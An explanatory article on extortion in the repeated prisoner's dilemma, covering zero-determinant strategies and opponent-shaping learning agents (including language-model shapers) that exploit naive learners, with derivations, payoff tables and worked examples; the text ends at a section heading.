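# Extortion and exploitation of naive learners by shaping agents

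## What is extortion in a repeated game, and what is a shaping agent?

In game theory, extortion is a way of playing a repeated game that holds the other player to the smaller share of whatever the two gain by cooperating. A shaping agent, or shaper, chooses its behaviour for the effect it has on how another agent learns. The idea of extortion comes from mathematics, and that of shaping from machine learning. They overlap when one player adjusts its strategy step by step to raise its own score, and the other player steers those adjustments to its own benefit. Nearly all the work on the subject uses the prisoner's dilemma.

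### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played often

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R. If both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. Any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives X's payoff first.

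| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory for nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess.

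When the game is played once, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who each maximize their own score therefore both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

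In a repeated game, a player can respond to what the other player did in earlier rounds. How much this matters depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If they know that it lasts exactly 100 rounds, round 100 is an ordinary one-shot game and both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People mostly ignore it in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little difference between how people play long games of known length and games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. If each round is instead followed by another with some probability w, there is no known last round from which to start the argument.

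Suppose Y cooperates first and then copies X's previous move. If X always cooperates, X can expect 3/(1 − w) in total. If X always defects, X gets 5 once and then 1 a round, which is worse than always cooperating when w exceeds one half. X could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, for 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, but this is worse than always cooperating when w exceeds two thirds. Above two thirds, X can do no better than to cooperate throughout.

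Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no strategy does better than defecting against someone who always defects. The indefinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, some good for both players, some bad for both, and some better for one than the other. Which equilibrium two players reach depends on the path they take, and this gives a shaping agent a chance to influence the outcome.

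### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy can use the whole history of play, but most of the theory concerns memory-one strategies, which use only the previous round. A memory-one strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move written first. Some studies add a fifth probability for the opening move, though that move hardly matters in a long game.

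The restriction to memory-one strategies is less limiting than it might seem. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a memory-one player. Whatever strategy the player with the longer memory uses, some memory-one strategy would give both players the same scores.

Always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, the copying strategy from the calculation above, is (1, 0, 1, 0) because it cooperates after CC and DC, the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated. It became famous when it won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against more than sixty entries, but in a close rerun two decades later it came fourteenth out of fifty. It also does badly when players make mistakes, since one accidental defection between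 two tit-for-tat players starts a long exchange of retaliation. With occasional errors, their average payoff falls to 2.25, the mean of the four payoffs, which is what they would get if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

Win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). It repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. Two such players recover from a slip within two rounds, because the slip leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both switch back to cooperation. The strategy does badly against a constant defector. It cooperates every second round, so it averages 0.5 while the defector averages 3.

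### Extortion without a threat

Over a long game, tit-for-tat gives both players the same average score, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson showed that it belongs to a large family, the zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, each of which forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores. Many of these relations are far from equality.

Call whatever a player earns above P its surplus. A player X extorts Y when X's strategy guarantees

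(X's score − P) = χ × (Y's score − P), with χ greater than 1.

The number χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 1 the split is even, as with tit-for-tat.

The strategy (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0) has an extortion factor of 2 under the usual payoffs. If Y always cooperates, X defects occasionally, and in the long run there are three rounds of mutual cooperation for every round in which X defects alone. Y averages 2.25 and X averages 3.5, so their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 1.25 and 2.5. If Y always defects, the pair soon gets stuck in mutual defection, because X never cooperates after it, and both earn 1. Whatever else Y does, X's long-run surplus is double Y's.

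X's four probabilities put pressure on Y because Y can raise its own score above 1 only in ways that raise X's twice as fast. Unlike extortion in the ordinary sense, this involves no demand or threat, and the players exchange only moves. X does not have to watch or react, and Press and Dyson joke that an extortioner facing the right kind of opponent can go to lunch while the strategy runs.

### Naive learners

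The right kind of opponent is one that adapts in pursuit of its own score and gives no thought to why the other player behaves as it does. Press and Dyson call it an "evolutionary" player; machine-learning researchers call it a naive learner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its rule in a form that comes to this:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of its own score

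The parameters are the learner's probabilities of cooperating. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to them would raise the learner's expected score fastest against the other player's current strategy. The learner takes a small step in that direction, then recomputes the gradient after playing again. At each step it assumes the other player's strategy is fixed. This assumption is wrong if the other player is also learning, because the learner's moves then influence what the other player learns.

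Two naive learners usually end up in mutual defection. Each typically starts with random probabilities of cooperating, which don't depend systematically on the other player's last move. Against a player whose behaviour does not depend on one's own, the repeated game reduces to the single game, in which defecting earns 1 or 2 more, depending on the other's move. Both gradients therefore tend to point towards defection. As each learner defects more, the other has less reason to cooperate, and once both are defecting, any small move back towards cooperation lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. The update rule has no term for how each player's defection teaches the other to defect.

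In experiments, pairs of naive learners tend to end up defecting against each other. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, they averaged −1.98 a round in a game where mutual defection scores −2 and mutual cooperation −1. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of a small open language model, gemma-2-2b-it, to play for their own score. Both players finished at 1.00, the mutual-defection payoff in that version of the game. The repeated game also has cooperative equilibria, but as Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, learners that simply maximise their own reward rarely find them.

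### Shaping agents

A shaping agent accounts for its effect on the other player's learning, which a naive learner ignores. The simplest version is LOLA, from Foerster and colleagues' paper "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness". A naive learner adjusts its strategy to score better against the other player's current strategy, while a LOLA agent adjusts its strategy to score better against the one the other player will have after its next learning step. That step depends partly on what the LOLA agent does now, so the agent can choose its behaviour to influence the step in its favour. This adds a second term to the gradient, which is the effect of the agent's parameters on the other player's update multiplied by the effect of that update on the agent's own score.

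When two LOLA agents trained together, they mostly learned something like tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation. Nobody had programmed the strategy in, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that it surprised the researchers. Shaping is therefore not hostile in itself. Each agent pursued its own score, and influence over the other's learning happened to lead both out of mutual defection.

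LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built a shaper that plays a larger game, in which each "move" is a complete strategy for the next episode of the prisoner's dilemma and the other player updates its parameters between episodes. The shaper is trained to maximize its total reward over 100 of these updates, so it can accept a low reward in an early episode if that makes the learner easier to exploit later. Meulemans and colleagues call agents trained across many of their co-player's updates "learning-aware".

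Press and Dyson's extortioner can also be a very simple kind of shaper. It chooses one strategy for the effect it will have on a learner, then keeps that strategy fixed while the learner adapts.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The studies use different payoffs, so −1.98 and 1.00 can describe practically the same result. A normalised score makes this visible:

normalised score = (score − P) / (R − P)

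On the normalised scale, mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1. The pairs of naive learners above score 0.02 and 0.00, and the pair of LOLA agents scores 0.94. The extortion factor is the ratio of the two players' normalised scores. The extortioner's 3.5 and its victim's 2.25 become 1.25 and 0.625, so the factor is 2.

| Payoffs T / R / P / S | Used by | T, normalised | S, normalised |
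|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 3 / 1 / 0 | Press and Dyson | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 / 1 / 0 / −1 | Meulemans and colleagues | 2 | −1 |
| 0 / −1 / −2 / −3 | Foerster and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | 2 | −1 |
| 4 / 3 / 1 / 0 | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The two middle rows are the same game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, so normalised scores from those studies can be compared directly. Comparisons with the other rows need more care, because normalising fixes the values of mutual defection and mutual cooperation but not the highest and lowest payoffs. In the language-model experiment, a player who defected against a cooperator in every round would have a normalised score of only 1.5. The temptation to defect on a cooperator, relative to the gain from cooperating, is half as large there as in the other three games.

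### Exploitation in the wider sense

Extortion is an enforced split of the surplus that gives the victim less than an even split would. It is one kind of exploitation, which is any shaping of a learner that benefits the shaper at the learner's expense. Some other kinds are worse for the learner, and a short argument shows that they cannot be extortion in the strict sense.

An extorted player never averages less than P, so its normalised score never falls below 0. If it did average less than P, the enforced relation would put the extortioner even further below P, and together they would average less than 2P a round, which is impossible in all four games. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the pair earns a total of 2 when both defect, 5 when one does and 6 when neither does.

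Trained shapers have pushed learners below that line. Against the shaper of Lu and colleagues, a naive learner averaged −2.14 and the shaper −0.51, or −0.14 and 1.49 when normalised. Garcia Segura and colleagues report a larger loss for the learner, which scored 0.10 to their language-model shaper's 3.96, or −0.45 and 1.48 when normalised. The two shapers' normalised scores are almost equal, but the language-model shaper had nearly reached its maximum of 1.5, while Lu and colleagues' shaper was well short of its maximum of 2.

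A player who defects in every round earns at least P, because it receives either P or T each time. These learners would have done better by always defecting instead of learning.

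## How can one player fix the relation between both scores?

An extortioner can fix how the surplus is split by choosing only four probabilities, without knowing the opponent's strategy. Press and Dyson proved that such strategies exist by writing both average scores as determinants in which one column depends only on the extortioner's strategy. A shorter proof uses little more than addition and also gives the margin of error in a game of limited length.

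### From two strategies to two average scores

Suppose both players use memory-one strategies. X cooperates with probability p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after CC, CD, DC and DD respectively, where X's move is written first. Y's probabilities q₁ to q₄ follow the same order, but with Y's move first. After CD, for example, Y has defected against a cooperator, so Y cooperates next with probability q₃. The players choose independently, so multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each outcome in the next round.

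| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| **CD** | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| **DC** | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| **DD** | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

A process whose next step depends only on its present state is a Markov chain. In a long game, this chain normally spends fixed shares of its time, v₁ to v₄, in the four outcomes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average scores are

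X's score = 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄

Y's score = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄

All eight probabilities affect the four shares, so it looks as if neither player could control anything about the scores alone.

### The column that only X controls

A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. Press and Dyson's derivation uses two of its properties. Adding one column to another leaves the determinant unchanged, and the determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another.

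1. Subtract 1 from each diagonal entry of the table above (CC to CC, CD to CD and so on). Multiplying the entries of any column by the long-run shares v₁ to v₄ and adding them up now gives zero, because each outcome begins as often as it ends.
2. Replace the last column with any four numbers f₁ to f₄, one for each outcome. The determinant is then a weighted sum of these four numbers, with weights that depend only on the other three columns. The weights are proportional to v₁ to v₄, since both sets of numbers give zero when multiplied into the first three columns. The determinant is therefore proportional to the long-run average of f.
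3. Add the first column to the second and to the third. This produces the following table.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| **CD** | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| **DC** | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| **DD** | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

Column 2 no longer contains Y's probabilities. The first two columns covered the two outcomes in which X cooperates next, so together they give X's overall chance of cooperating, which doesn't depend on Y's next move.

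Now let f be a combination of the two players' payoffs: α times X's payoff, plus β times Y's payoff, plus a constant γ. If X chooses its probabilities so that column 2 is a multiple of column 4, the determinant is zero, and so is the long-run average of f. X has then enforced

α × (X's score) + β × (Y's score) + γ = 0

Y can still change columns 1 and 3, but the determinant stays zero whatever those changes are. Zero-determinant strategies are named for this property.

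The formula gives a value proportional to the average. Getting the average itself requires dividing by the determinant with f₁ to f₄ all equal to 1, so the formula fails when that determinant is zero. This happens with two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate forever, defect forever or alternate, depending on their first moves.

### A proof by adding up

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a proof without determinants and credits it to the game theorists Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. The proof starts from the fact that each entry in column 2 is the change in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC, X has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability p₁, so the change is p₁ − 1. After DC, X has just defected and will cooperate with probability p₃, so the change is p₃.

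The expected changes over n rounds add up to X's probability of cooperating in round n + 1 minus its probability of cooperating in round 1, because all the intermediate terms cancel. This difference lies between −1 and 1 for any n, so it tends to zero when divided by n, and the long-run average of column 2 is zero. If column 2 is a multiple of f, the long-run average of f is also zero.

This argument doesn't use Y's strategy, so it holds even if Y remembers the whole game or switches strategies at every move. Press and Dyson needed two appendices to show that Y can't avoid the relation in either of these ways. The argument also covers pairs like the two tit-for-tat players.

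*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) shows that the total expected deviation from the enforced relation, not divided by the number of rounds, stays below a constant however long the game lasts. This is useful against an opponent whose behaviour never settles. Ueda's example is a player who cooperates up to round 3, defects up to round 9, cooperates up to round 27 and so on. The share of rounds in which this player has cooperated swings between about a quarter and three quarters forever, so the long-run average doesn't exist, but tit-for-tat still keeps the two scores close together. The bound is already implicit in Akin's proof, where the sum of the changes never exceeds 1 in size. Ueda states it as a separate result, for any finite number of players and moves.

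### Fixing the opponent's score

X's four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so in column 2 the entries for CC and CD can only be zero or negative, and those for DC and DD only zero or positive. X can always shrink a combination of payoffs to bring it within range, but shrinking doesn't change its signs. So X can enforce a relation only if the combination is never positive in the outcomes where X cooperates and never negative in those where X defects, or the other way round.

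Suppose X wants to fix Y's score at some number r. The combination is r minus Y's payoff, which is r − 3 after CC, r − 5 after CD, r after DC and r − 1 after DD. The signs are right when r lies between 1 and 3, and in general when it lies between P and R. Strategies that fix the opponent's score are called equalizers. In terms of X's probabilities, Press and Dyson found that

Y's score = [(1 − p₁)P + p₄R] / [(1 − p₁) + p₄]

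No strategy could fix Y's score below 1 or above 3. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) points out that Y can secure at least 1 by always defecting and can keep its own score to at most 3 by always cooperating.

The strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) fixes Y's score at 2. If Y always cooperates, two thirds of the rounds are CC and one third DC, so Y averages 2 and X averages 3.67. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, so Y again averages 2, but X averages only 0.75. X therefore has complete control over Y's score, but its own score depends on Y, who has no selfish reason to cooperate as X would like. Ueda simulated a million runs of this strategy against an opponent who moves at random, and the total expected deviation from 2 points a round stayed within the predicted limit of 3 points.

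X can overcome Y's indifference by varying the score it sets for Y over time. Press and Dyson suggest that X could tie this score to any property of Y's last 1,000 moves, and so reward Y for whatever behaviour X chooses. X would have to vary the score slowly, because it can only detect Y's behaviour by averaging over many rounds.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had found strategies similar to equalizers before 2012, as Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) note in *Extortion under Uncertainty*.

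### Failing to fix one's own score

X cannot do the same for its own score. The combination would be α times X's payoff plus γ. It must be zero or negative after CC, where X earns 3, and zero or positive after DD, where X earns 1, so α cannot be positive. It must also be zero or negative after CD, where X earns 0, and zero or positive after DC, where X earns 5, so α cannot be negative. That leaves α = 0 and γ = 0. (Reversing all the signs leads to the same result.)

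Column 2 then consists of zeros, which corresponds to the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0). A player using this strategy repeats its first move forever and enforces no relation between the scores.

### The extortion formula

For extortion, X wants its own surplus to be χ times Y's. X therefore sets column 2 equal to

φ × [(X's payoff − P) − χ × (Y's payoff − P)]

where φ is a positive scale parameter. Writing this out for the four outcomes gives

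- p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)
- p₂ = 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]
- p₃ = φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]
- p₄ = 0

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the strategy is (1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0). As φ grows, the second probability reaches 0 before the others leave the range 0 to 1, so φ can take any value above 0 and up to 1/(4χ + 1). For other payoffs, the upper limit is 1/[(P − S) + χ(T − P)], provided that T + S is at least 2P. An extortionate strategy therefore exists for every χ above 1.

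φ determines how readily X changes its behaviour and has no effect on the split. When φ is small, X usually repeats its last move, and the scores take longer to reach the enforced relation. The strategy with an extortion factor of 2 in the previous section, (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0), has φ = 1/16, below its maximum of 1/9.

### An extortion factor of 3, worked by hand

This example uses χ = 3 and the largest possible φ, 1/13. The fourth column below shows how far each outcome moves the players from the 3-to-1 split. The number is positive when X has received more than the split allows and negative when X has received less.

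| Outcome | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's − 3 × Y's | X's next chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 9/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/13 = 7/13 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X's strategy is (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). X becomes less likely to cooperate after an outcome that leaves it short of its share and more likely to cooperate after one that gives it too much, in proportion to the shortfall or excess.

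If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. X leaves CC with probability 4/13 and returns to it from DC with probability 7/13. In the long run, X must leave as often as it returns, so the time spent in CC and DC is in the ratio 7 to 4. X cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, and the scores are

X's score = 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73

Y's score = 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 0 = 21/11, or about 1.91

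The surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, which is 3 to 1.

If the opponent cooperates less, the surplus is smaller but is split in the same ratio. For example, if Y chooses each move by tossing a coin, X cooperates in 7/24 of the rounds. X then scores 2.56 and Y scores 1.52, which are surpluses of 1.56 and 0.52.

Ueda's bound is 1/φ here, so over any number of rounds, X's total expected surplus differs from three times Y's by at most 13 points, or 0.013 points a round in a game of 1,000 rounds. If X opens with defection, the discrepancy can only be in X's favour. Press and Dyson's example with χ = 3 uses half the maximum φ, giving the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). It produces the same long-run scores against a full cooperator, but the bound doubles to 26 points. They chose the midpoint because extreme values of φ are more likely to produce endless "duels", in which the players get locked into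 one pattern of play.

### Why greed has a limit

Since X can choose any extortion factor, it might seem that X should choose an enormous one. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the scores are

X's score = (2 + 13χ) / (2 + 3χ)

Y's score = (12 + 3χ) / (2 + 3χ)

| χ | Rounds in which X cooperates | X's score | Y's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
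| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 53% | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| 100 | 34% | 4.31 | 1.03 | 5.34 |
| No limit | 33% | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

As χ grows, X's score rises towards 13/3, with most of the increase at low values of χ. X gains 0.73 points a round by moving from an even split to χ = 3, but only another 0.58 by moving from there to χ = 100. X takes a larger share by defecting more often, which reduces the players' combined score.

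Y's incentive to cooperate shrinks as χ grows. Y gains 10/(2 + 3χ) points a round by moving from constant defection to full cooperation, which is 0.91 when χ is 3 and 0.03 when χ is 100. In the limit the gain is zero, and a learner that follows its own score would have no reason to move towards cooperation. X also can't reach the full temptation payoff of 5 this way, because it has to cooperate in at least a third of the rounds to keep a full cooperator from scoring less than a constant defector.

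### Generous strategies

An extortionate relation is anchored at P, since both players earn P when neither has a surplus. X can move the anchor. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, write the whole family as

κ − (X's score) = χ × (κ − Y's score)

where the anchor κ can lie anywhere from P to R. Setting κ = P gives extortion. As χ grows without limit, the strategy becomes an equalizer that fixes Y's score at κ. With χ = 1 the anchor drops out, and the two scores are equal.

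Setting κ = R gives the generous strategies. Press and Dyson did not discuss them, but Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin did in a commentary the same year. X's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is now χ times Y's, so X bears the larger part of any loss. With the usual payoffs and the largest possible φ, Shulman gives the strategy as

(1, (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2), 1, 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2))

For χ = 3 this is (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11). X never defects after mutual cooperation, and it sometimes cooperates even after Y defects.

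| Strategy for X | Scores if Y always cooperates (X, Y) | Scores if Y always defects (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Equalizer fixing Y's score at 2: (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 3.67, 2.00 | 0.75, 2.00 |
| Extortion with χ = 3: (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, χ = 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Generous with χ = 3: (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.69, 2.23 |

A generous player never outscores its opponent, and a constant defector can push it below the mutual-defection payoff. But its opponent does best by cooperating fully, which gives both players R = 3. If Y averaged R or more, the enforced relation would put X at R or more too. Since the pair cannot average more than R each, Y can reach R only when X does as well. Akin calls strategies with this property "good" if they always cooperate after mutual cooperation. Two players who use good strategies and open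 with cooperation are in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone.

Under both extortionate and generous strategies, any change that raises Y's score raises X's by χ times as much. The strategies differ in who is ahead when Y doesn't cooperate fully, and in how the players divide the score when Y does.

### Short games

So far we have assumed that the game is endless, or long enough that its ending doesn't matter. In *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, Ichinose and Masuda (2018) instead assume that each round is followed by another with probability w. Each player's score is then their expected total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds. The same mathematics applies to an endless game in which players discount future payoffs by a factor of w per round.

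In such a game, X can keep the extortionate split by opening with defection and dividing each of its four probabilities by w. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/13, the first probability becomes (9/13)/w, which is valid only if w is at least 9/13, or about 0.69. No other choice of φ allows a lower w. At w = 9/13, the strategy becomes (1, 0, 7/9, 0), and the game lasts 3.25 rounds on average. Against a full cooperator, X and Y still average 41/11 and 21/11.

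Extortion is possible even in such a short game, but the relation holds only for expected scores, and a single game of three rounds can end quite differently. For example, if X and Y play one round and both defect, neither gets any surplus.

Milder extortion needs longer games. The minimum w is 7/9 for χ = 2, which means 4.5 rounds on average, and it falls towards 1/2 as χ grows. X opens by defecting, so if Y cooperates in the first round, X receives more than its share and has to return the excess through rounds of mutual cooperation. Each of these rounds shifts the balance by 2(χ − 1) points, which is very little when χ is close to 1. At χ = 1 the shift is zero, so no strategy can enforce equal scores in a discounted prisoner's dilemma. Dimou and McAvoy prove this for strategies with any amount of memory. Tit-for-tat guarantees equal scores only when the game goes on forever without discounting.

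Ichinose and Masuda found that equalizers, extortionate strategies and generous strategies share the same threshold for w, which is the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). For the usual payoffs it is 1/2. An equalizer can exist when w equals the threshold, but the other two need w to be above it. An extortioner must start by defecting, and a generous player must start by cooperating. An equalizer can start with either move, although the choice affects the score it imposes.

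### Noise

Mistakes weaken extortion more than short games do. Hao and colleagues studied games in which each player sees only an unreliable signal of the other's move. X can still enforce linear relations, because misreading a move mixes X's probabilities in a predictable way. But X can no longer guarantee itself a score at least as high as Y's, even when errors are rare.

An extortioner must never cooperate after DD, or a constant defector would profit, but it must sometimes cooperate after DC, or a cooperator would gain nothing. If X sometimes mistakes its opponent's defection for cooperation, it will occasionally take DD for DC. X can then be sure of never cooperating after DD only if it never cooperates after DC either, and in that case the extortion formula has no solution.

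Hao and colleagues call what remains "weak extortion", in which X moves the anchor somewhat above the mutual-defection payoff and still gains χ points for every point that Y gains. Suppose χ is 3, X misreads one move in twenty, and the average payoffs remain 5, 3, 1 and 0. The lowest possible anchor is then about 1.19. X still beats a full cooperator by 3.66 to 2.02, but loses by 0.97 to 1.12 against a constant defector, whom an extortioner could previously hold to a draw. This loss is small for a shaper facing a learner, since the learner still has an incentive to cooperate.

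*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) combines observation errors with discounting. With the same average payoffs and one misread move in ten, its formulas allow X to fix Y's score only between 1.125 and 2.75, compared with 1 to 3 without errors. The minimum w rises from 0.5 to 0.61. Once X misreads two moves in seven, no equalizer exists for any w.

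Observation errors don't give a player new ways to control the scores. According to *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019), only zero-determinant strategies and unconditional strategies, which cooperate with the same probability every round, can enforce a linear relation in a game with such errors. Ichinose and Masuda proved the same for memory-one strategies in discounted games without errors. Unconditional strategies can't be used for extortion, because when X plays one, anything Y does to raise its own score lowers X's.

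### More memory, more moves and more players

Dimou and McAvoy answer this question for two players with any finite number of moves. X can enforce a relation if it has one way of moving that keeps the relation's value at zero or above, whatever Y does, and another that keeps it at zero or below. Either may involve chance. This extends the sign test used above for equalizers. If the game has discounting, X also needs a high enough w, and the paper gives a formula for the minimum. Linear programming can efficiently check the conditions and construct a strategy.

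More memory doesn't give X more control. If any strategy, however complicated, can enforce a relation, then so can one that mixes two fixed ways of moving and uses only Y's last move and the probabilities X used in the last round. This complements Press and Dyson's result that extra memory doesn't help Y.

Dimou and McAvoy also consider constraints that are not combinations of the two players' payoffs. X can assign any number to each outcome and, if the conditions hold, make the average of those numbers zero. This generally confines the two scores to an area instead of a line. X could use such a constraint to guarantee an inequality between the scores without fixing their exact relation.

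The kinds of control that are possible depend heavily on the game. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, study a market in which several firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. They look mainly at strategies in which a firm switches between two levels of output. Such a firm cannot fix its rivals' combined profit at any value. The rivals can always earn zero by producing nothing, so the firm can't hold them to a positive profit or to a loss. It can't hold them to zero either, because they can produce so much that they make a loss.

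Extortion also fails, because no strategy of this two-level type gives the firm a multiple greater than 1 of its rivals' average surplus. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm can fix its own profit, but only at zero or at a loss. It can also guarantee itself exactly the average profit of its rivals. In simulations, a firm using this last strategy led a single learning rival to collude, with both firms restricting output to keep the price up, but the strategy failed to produce collusion with two learning rivals.

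## Why does a self-interested learner give in?

Against an extortioner that never changes its strategy, a learner that wants to maximize its own score should cooperate in every round. Most of the surplus goes to the extortioner, but the learner gets a fixed fraction of it, so the learner scores highest when the surplus is largest. Whether a learner that improves in small steps will reach full cooperation depends on the payoffs and on the extortioner keeping its strategy fixed while the learner adapts.

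### The best response to extortion

When χ = 3 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, Y always receives a quarter of the pair's total surplus, so it does best by making that total as large as possible. The surplus is 4 in a round of mutual cooperation, 3 when only one player defects and 0 when both defect.

Y can't have mutual cooperation in every round, because the 3-to-1 split would then fail. Each round of CC departs from that split by −4, each round of CD by −13 and each round of DC by +7, and these departures have to cancel in the long run.

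- If Y never defects, four rounds of DC offset seven of CC, and the total surplus averages 40/11, or about 3.64.
- If Y's cooperation never coincides with X's, thirteen rounds of DC offset seven of CD, and the average is 3.
- Rounds of DD need no offsetting, but their surplus is 0.

Every long game against this extortioner is a mix of these three patterns, so the total surplus can't average more than 3.64. Y can get at most a quarter of that, 0.91, and only if it almost never defects.

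### The first step away from defection

A naive learner doesn't compute this, because it only takes small steps. Constant defection, (0, 0, 0, 0), is the least promising starting point, because X never cooperates after mutual defection either.

Suppose Y now cooperates very occasionally after mutual defection, and X plays (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). When Y makes its cooperative move, X is still defecting, so Y earns 0 instead of 1. In the next round, X cooperates with probability 7/13 while Y has gone back to defecting, and Y then earns 5 instead of 1. After that, X defects again. Y's expected gain from the whole episode is

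−1 + 4 × 7/13 = 15/13, or about 1.15

X's expected gain is 4 − 7/13 = 45/13, three times as much. Press and Dyson give the general formula for how fast Y's score rises with its probability of cooperating after mutual defection:

(T − S)(S + T − 2P) / [(P − S) + χ(T − P)]

With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, this is 5 × 3 / 13, again 15/13. The other three components of the gradient are zero at this point, since a constant defector never reaches the outcomes they apply to. The scale parameter φ doesn't appear in the formula. With a smaller φ, X rewards Y's cooperation less often but keeps cooperating for longer once it starts.

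Two naive learners stuck in mutual defection give each other no such reward. But the incentive weakens as the extortioner gets greedier, from 3 against tit-for-tat to 0.37 at χ = 10 and 0.04 at χ = 100. A learner that estimates its score from a limited number of rounds could easily miss an incentive of 0.04.

T is greater than S and the denominator is positive, so the sign of the gradient depends only on whether T + S exceeds 2P. If it does, a round in which one player defects alone is worth more to the pair than a round of mutual defection, so Y's occasional cooperation creates a surplus that Y shares in. If T + S is less than 2P, Y shares in a loss instead. With T = 5 and S = 0, raising P above 2.5 reverses the sign.

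*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) studies a game of this kind, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3. At χ = 3 the gradient is −5/9, and no small step from constant defection raises Y's score. Full cooperation would earn Y 5/13 more a round, but a learner that follows the gradient would never reach it, and the extortioner would earn nothing above P. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the same extortioner scores lower than its opponent, averaging −0.52 to the opponent's −0.17, because the enforced relation makes X's losses, like its gains, three times Y's.

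### From the first step to the last
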